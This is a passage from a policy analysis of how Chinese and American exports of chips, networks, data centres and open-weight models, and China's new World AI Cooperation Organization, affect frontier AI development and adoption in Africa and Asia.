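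In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement within days. Huawei said it had not sold any of the chips in Malaysia. That month the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips could break American law because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The US government was therefore trying to control the market for a foreign competitor's product as well as its own companies' sales.

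Huawei sells more cloud services than AI chips abroad, though it is still small compared with the American companies. In Richardson and colleagues' data, Chinese companies' projects outside China accounted for only 1 percent of all the investment. Chinese companies were the only operators with identified investment in 8 countries, compared with 26 for American companies. Chinese operators were concentrated in countries including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh.

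Reports of Huawei's chip offers mention no conditions on who could use the chips, such as the American limits on Chinese customers. Having no such conditions could attract a host that dislikes supervision. But a host that lets Huawei run its cloud would still rely on a company subject to Chinese law, and Huawei has so few chips to spare that it could easily favour its customers at home.

### Whether the controls drive customers away

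Critics say the controls will push other countries towards China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could help Chinese developers sell theirs abroad. Even a government that hasn't lost access itself could draw that conclusion, because it has seen Washington withdraw two models from everyone.

The objection is most convincing for models because they are the easiest part to replace. A company that lost Fable 5 in June could switch to an open-weight Chinese model almost immediately, though it might have to accept lower quality and rewrite some of its software.

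Chips are much harder to replace. Moonshot rents Nvidia's chips overseas, and losing them is expected to double the time between its releases, which suggests that Huawei cannot supply enough good ones. A Malaysian data centre that wanted Huawei's chips would have to compete with Chinese developers for its limited output. The early reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers also suggest that they would rather lose their Chinese clients than their American chips.

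That could change if Huawei increases production, and the controls give China a strong reason to help it do so. They also give host governments a reason to buy from several suppliers even when American chips are better. G42 made the opposite choice in 2023, but it received chips and investment in return. A smaller country that faces the same restrictions without such an offer has less reason to stay with American suppliers once it has an alternative.

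## What exported infrastructure contributes to frontier AI

Exported infrastructure helps the exporter build better frontier AI only if it provides something developers need, such as compute, researchers, data or money. A country's switch to a Chinese open-weight model, for example, doesn't necessarily help the model's developer build a better one.

### Compute and researchers

China gets little compute from the infrastructure it has built abroad. Its companies made about 1 percent of the investment recorded in the survey of data centres outside the United States. Chinese developers train models in other countries, but mostly on Nvidia chips, so they depend on foreign infrastructure that China didn't export. The US government is now trying to block their access to these chips.

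American companies own many of their foreign data centres and can use them for their own models. OpenAI, for example, is due to help operate part of the campus in Abu Dhabi. Some of that capacity will probably be used to answer customers' questions instead of training new models, but this still frees chips elsewhere.

Exported networks create jobs mainly for technicians. The Huawei recruit in Cairo who cleaned customers' data did useful work, but it was very different from designing a frontier model. China has promised about 5,000 training places through its cooperation centres, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Some trainees may later join Chinese AI companies, though the programme is meant to spread skills from China to other countries. American developers recruit worldwide through universities and high salaries, which don't depend on who built a country's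 phone network.

### What networks collect and what models need

Developers build a general-purpose language model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text and computer code, much of it from the web. Developers then train it on examples that people have written or other models have generated. They also give it tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems and programming exercises. The model tries each task many times, and the training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to a correct answer.

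Networks and cameras collect very different material.

| What the exporter might obtain | What a general-purpose model could learn from it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Records of who contacted whom, when and where | Very little, because they contain no language or reasoning | Low value |
| Messages and web traffic | Everyday language, especially where little published text exists | Encryption hides most of it |
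| Street video | How people and vehicles move | A fixed camera films the same scene for months |
| Conversations with a chatbot | What people ask for and which answers fail | Usually only the company running the chatbot has them |

The amount of text isn't the problem. Suppose 20 million people each send 30 messages a day, with ten words in each:

20 million × 30 × 10 × 365 = about 2.2 trillion words a year

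DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), equivalent to perhaps 11 trillion English words. The messages sent in a medium-sized country would add up to a fifth of that in a year. But WhatsApp and similar services encrypt messages so that neither the phone company nor its vendor can read them. Ordinary text messages pass through the core network in readable form, and an engineer with the right access could copy them. Most would be short and repetitive, with few of the worked solutions and tested programs that make models better at reasoning.

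The best-documented foreign source of training data for Chinese developers is the output of American AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) jointly report that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and copy their abilities. The committees are campaigning against Chinese models, so they have a reason to emphasise copying over original work. But if they are right, Chinese developers can get some of the world's most useful training data through internet accounts, without any infrastructure abroad.

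### Languages, video and records of use

Foreign data could matter more for languages with little text on the web. *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that draws on a *New York Times* report, describes tests by the Ugandan developer Ernest Mwebaze. He found that Alibaba's model handled dozens of Ugandan languages better than models from Meta and Google. He used Alibaba's model to build Sunflower, which gives farmers weather forecasts and advice in their own languages.

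The article doesn't explain why Alibaba's model did better. Alibaba may have found more text in these languages, or its model may have learned more from related ones. Alibaba probably didn't rely on Uganda's phone networks, because it doesn't build them. Mwebaze could adapt the model with his own data without sending that data to Alibaba. If he published the data, Alibaba and Google could both use it.

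Mbugua Njihia, a Kenyan technology expert, says in Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) that developers can retrain open models for local languages with relatively small datasets. A vendor that secretly copied text messages in a rare language might therefore gain something from them. No such case is known, and paying speakers of the language to write or record examples would be simpler and produce better data.

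No developer is known to have trained a general-purpose model on video from an exported camera system. Video is valuable for training models that generate it, and some researchers think future general-purpose models will learn about the physical world from it, but ByteDance already has videos from TikTok and Google has those on YouTube. A police camera records one junction, whereas those collections include millions of different scenes, along with sound and captions.

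Records of how people use a model are probably the most useful foreign data. If thousands of users rephrase the same question after a bad answer, the developer learns what to fix and can use the failures as practice tasks for the model. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China, so conversations with its chatbot can reach China from users in Africa and Asia. These conversations are sent through an app, however, and would reach DeepSeek just as easily over a network built by Ericsson.

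When a customer runs an open-weight model itself, the developer normally receives no such records. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States. Alibaba need not see any of the exchanges that an assistant using these models has with guests and hosts, which number about 80,000 a day, or about 29 million a year.

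American companies probably collect more of this information than Chinese ones. By July 2025, people had downloaded the ChatGPT app about seven times as often as DeepSeek's. Most American developers promise not to train on business customers' data by default, but many of their ordinary users abroad must change a setting to get the same protection.

### What Huawei's foreign sales pay for

Huawei's foreign sales bring in far more than its data could plausibly be worth. The company had revenue of 880.9 billion yuan ($126 billion) in 2025, of which 616.2 billion came from China, according to Zhang Yushuo (2026), in *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’*. The overseas share was therefore:

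(880.9 − 616.2) / 880.9 = 30 percent

Huawei's revenue outside China was about $38 billion in 2025. Chilukuri and Scanlon's figure of nearly $50 billion for 2024 looks too high. Huawei's total revenue grew by only 2.2 percent in 2025 and its Chinese revenue barely changed, so its overseas revenue in 2024 must have been about $35 billion. In 2025, revenue rose 16 percent in Asia-Pacific outside China and 8.8 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined.

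Huawei (2026) also reports spending 192.3 billion yuan (about $27.5 billion) on research and development. For comparison, The Information reported that OpenAI, whose accounts are not public, had revenue of about $4.3 billion and research and development costs of $6.7 billion in the first half of 2025.

| | Huawei, all of 2025 | OpenAI, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $126 billion | $4.3 billion |
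| Research and development | $27.5 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Research and development as a share of revenue | 22% | 156% |

At that rate, Huawei was spending about twice as much as OpenAI on research and development. The gap is probably smaller now because OpenAI has grown quickly since then. The totals are also misleading because nearly all of OpenAI's research is about AI, while Huawei's also covers antennas, phones, car systems, solar equipment and chips.

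A rough calculation shows how much smaller the contribution from exported networks might be. Infrastructure brings in 43 percent of Huawei's revenue. If the proportion is the same abroad, foreign infrastructure sales are worth about $16 billion a year. At the company's average rate of research spending, those sales would support about $3.5 billion of research, on everything from base stations to AI. The real figure could be higher or lower, because Huawei may sell quite a different mix of products abroad.

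China's strongest models also come mainly from companies other than Huawei, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). Huawei's revenue doesn't belong to these developers, so a tower it builds in the Solomon Islands doesn't directly fund them. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute.

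Exported infrastructure most plausibly contributes to frontier AI through chips. Foreign sales help Huawei pay to develop its Ascend processors, and better Ascend chips would ease the shortage that is holding Chinese developers back. This could become important. But Huawei earns 70 percent of its revenue at home, and the Chinese government has strong reasons to support its chip work anyway, so it is hard to say how much slower that work would be without foreign customers.

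The link between foreign sales and frontier models is more direct for American companies than for Chinese ones. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell cloud services worldwide and also finance frontier models. Microsoft, which earns about half its revenue outside the United States, has put billions of dollars into OpenAI. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google also builds its own frontier models. This evidence is stronger than the Chinese evidence, but it doesn't measure how much worse American models would be if the companies sold only at home.

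### Who uses Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly among software developers. The *New York Times* analysed data on 8 million users of OpenRouter, a service that offers about 400 models, and found that Chinese open models accounted for roughly half of all use, up from below 25 percent a year earlier. Nineteen of the 25 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, were also Chinese. Chatham House cites nearly one billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

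These figures don't mean that half the world's AI use is Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare prices, and its data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly. Downloads are also an unreliable measure of use, because one person may download a model many times or download it and never use it.

Developers in Africa say they choose Chinese models mainly because the models are cheap and can be modified. Michael Michie, who runs a Kenyan AI company, told Xinhua that most of his clients pick a Chinese model. Kenya has few AI chips, so a model that needs less computing power is easier to run there. Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, adapted a Chinese model to search about a million legal documents. He said the system cost about $25,000 to develop and maintain, and could have cost more than $1 million with a commercial American model such as Claude. Xinhua, as Chinese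 state media, has an interest in publicising such stories, but Simons's figures come from the *New York Times* report.

DeepSeek's chatbot has a smaller share of ordinary users. Microsoft estimated its 2025 market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 49 percent in Cuba, according to an Associated Press story carried by ClickOrlando (2026). The Associated Press put its share at between 11 and 14 percent in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, but the Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* gave higher figures of 18 percent for Ethiopia and 17 percent for Zimbabwe. Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products, so all these figures are approximate.

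American companies use Chinese models too. The congressional investigation, which began in April 2026 and reported on 20 November, looked at Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies used the models for customer support, programming and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), an article in The Record. The committees concluded that companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that American developers offered no comparable open model at that price.

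The committees compare this with Huawei's equipment, which American phone companies also bought because it was cheap and good enough. They point out that a company can rename an open model and build it into other products, which makes it harder to trace than a base station. But replacing a model doesn't require physical work on cell towers. The committees say it can take months of work, whereas removing Huawei's equipment has taken years.

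### Networks, prices and openness

Installed infrastructure doesn't determine which models people use. American companies use Qwen, a Chinese model, even though the United States has spent years removing Chinese equipment from its networks.

A Chinese-built network is not enough to make DeepSeek popular. Thibaut reports that Huawei had built around 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks by 2021, but DeepSeek's share is much lower even in the African countries where it does best. Southeast Asia has been a main focus of the Digital Silk Road, yet none of the ten countries where DeepSeek has its largest share are there. Those ten include Belarus, Cuba, Russia and Iran, where American services face restrictions. Poor access to American chatbots seems to predict DeepSeek's popularity better than Chinese networks do.

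Exported infrastructure may still help a model spread. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's spread mainly to its open licence and free chatbot, but adds that promotion and partnerships with companies such as Huawei have helped it in Africa. DeepSeek also tends to be popular where it is the default chatbot on Chinese phones. But people who buy cheaper phones are probably also more likely to want a free chatbot, so this pattern doesn't show how much of DeepSeek's popularity comes from being the default and how much from being free.

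CRI Online's *全球媒体聚焦* (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster's summary of the *New York Times* article, says that two decades of building networks and other infrastructure have earned Chinese companies trust in Africa. The companies also offer developers free computing credits and engineering help. A former Amazon cloud consultant said that some American companies' developer programmes took much longer to join. These advantages are credible, but a company doesn't need to have built infrastructure in a country to offer credits and engineering help there.

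The reasons for adopting Chinese AI are hard to separate in Kenya. Huawei built a data centre there, the country's main mobile payment system runs on Huawei technology, and some local projects plan to use DeepSeek against phone fraud. But Kenya also has few AI chips and many developers with little money. A proper test would compare countries with similar incomes and access to American services but different amounts of Chinese equipment. Until someone does that, price, openness and access are better supported explanations than infrastructure.

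### Using a model and shaping the next one

Even if Chinese infrastructure did spread Chinese models, the models' users would not decide what developers build next. The strongest Chinese models have come close to the frontier. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, behind two Anthropic models. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. No one has traced either achievement to users or equipment in host countries.

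Foreign users could contribute more in future. Developers around the world publish improved versions of open models, which the original developer can study along with everyone else. Adoption may also start to bring in money. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, but the House Homeland Security Committee says new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

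The committees also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who said China combines cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence. The quotation is evidence that some people close to the Chinese government see dependence as the aim, but it doesn't show that open models create it. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep its copy or switch to another model.

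Beijing could make foreign users of Chinese AI models more dependent by controlling who gets new versions. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be allowed to download the companies' model weights. Existing copies would keep running under a restriction but would gradually fall behind newer models. Chatham House expects a restriction to make Chinese models less attractive abroad, so Beijing would lose some of its influence by imposing one.

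For now, the clearest effect on the frontier is through competition. Chatham House notes that Nvidia has released an open-weight model, Nemotron 3.5, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for fewer American barriers to open models so that they can compete with Chinese ones. If American companies release more open models in response, foreign demand for Chinese models will have helped change what the leading country offers. But this pressure comes from good, cheap models and doesn't depend on who supplied the networks they run on.

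### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China might also influence frontier AI by shaping its rules. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists ten African and twelve Asian countries among the signatories. Eight more countries soon joined, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37, of which 13 are in Africa.

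According to the legal scholar Magliveras (2026), who reviewed the agreement article by article, the organisation covers only civilian AI. It is supposed to match countries that need AI with those that supply it, train people, encourage open-source work and coordinate members' strategies, rules and technical standards. A council of all members decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The agreement takes effect after only three countries ratify it, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

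None of these functions allows the organisation to license a model, inspect a data centre or fine a developer. Magliveras thinks it might eventually adopt binding principles and bring them to the United Nations. Such principles could matter, but the United States is not a member, so its AI developers would be outside the organisation's reach. The organisation has no power comparable to the American chip rule, which already affects what Chinese developers can train.

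China also can't count on winning every vote. If all 37 countries ratify the agreement and vote, a contested decision will need 25 votes to pass, so the 13 African members could block it by voting together.

The 11 African countries in the safe city survey provide a rough test of whether countries with Chinese infrastructure support the organisation more than others do. The ten that backed Huawei's New IP proposal in 2020 show whether support carries over from one Chinese initiative to the next.

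| African states | Joined the organisation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 in the safe city survey | 5 | 45% |
| The other 43 | 8 | 19% |
| The ten that backed New IP | 3 | 30% |
| The other 44 | 10 | 23% |

The safe city countries were more than twice as likely to join. This evidence is weak, because at least five of the 11 would have joined by chance about 8 percent of the time even if there were no connection. The survey also covers countries chosen for their large Chinese systems, and such countries may simply have more active governments. Nigeria and Egypt, two of the most important buyers, have not joined. Support for New IP barely predicts membership.

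The pattern in Asia is no clearer. Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), although its phone companies had kept Huawei out of their early 5G networks. Saudi Arabia is not a member, even though it joined China's 2017 statement on digital cooperation and Thibaut lists it among the states that align with China on AI governance.

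Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, warns that the organisation, open models, training and infrastructure will together create a "tech trap" worse than the debt trap. The comparison is weak because the evidence that China sets debt traps is poor. His concern about dependence is more reasonable for networks and data centres, which are expensive to replace. Leaving the organisation takes a year, and switching to another open model may take less time.

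China has also had some success at the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI and development by consensus, and China and Zambia lead a group of 80 countries and UN bodies that promotes training in AI. But because the resolution passed by consensus, governments with little Chinese infrastructure accepted it too.

Basu wrote in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (May 2026) that developing countries had not backed Beijing's new institution, even though many used Chinese AI. Two months later, 29 governments, most of them from developing countries, signed the agreement. The evidence better supports Basu's broader argument that countries can use Chinese technology or attend Chinese training without adopting China's political views. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge studied 327 policy documents from groups including the African Union and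 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and found that these groups rejected a choice between Washington and Beijing. The documents date from 2015 to 2024, but Kenya has since taken a similar position. It joined the institution in July, and a senior official in its technology ministry said that African countries want to use both American and Chinese technology.

INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, contrasts American control over chips and other core technologies with China's reliance on access, training, infrastructure and international institutions. The two approaches can coexist, as in Malaysia, which belongs to China's organisation but needs American permission to get the American chips its data centres depend on. Malaysia's membership gives China diplomatic support, but the United States still has more control over what Malaysia can build.

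### What African researchers say is missing

Host countries could influence frontier AI themselves, though few now have the means. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) write that Africa lacks computing power and technical expertise and has little say in international debates about AI safety. Only 26.8 percent of the African states they had data for showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. African countries had teams for computer security incidents, but none had an institute or office dedicated to AI safety.

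East Africa is severely short of computing power. All its data centres together draw less than 1 percent of the electrical power that the Abu Dhabi campus is designed to use. A developer in Nairobi can adapt a model that someone else has trained, but can't train a frontier model with so little computing capacity.

Segun and colleagues blame both China and the United States for "something of a digital land grab", citing Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and Microsoft's work with G42. Foreign data centres bring computing power that African developers need, but they give the host country little influence over the models inside them unless the contract reserves some capacity for local researchers or the country can train people to use it.

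They propose an African AI safety institute, an annual African Union forum, public education about AI and policies that protect the people most vulnerable to its effects. They also want an early-warning system for AI risks, with tests in more than 25 African languages. The tests may be the quickest way to influence frontier developers, because running them costs far less than training a model. Mwebaze's comparison in Uganda was an informal test of this kind. If African researchers published test results for every new model, developers that wanted African customers would have a reason to fix the failures the tests found, and governments would know how well a model performed before buying it.
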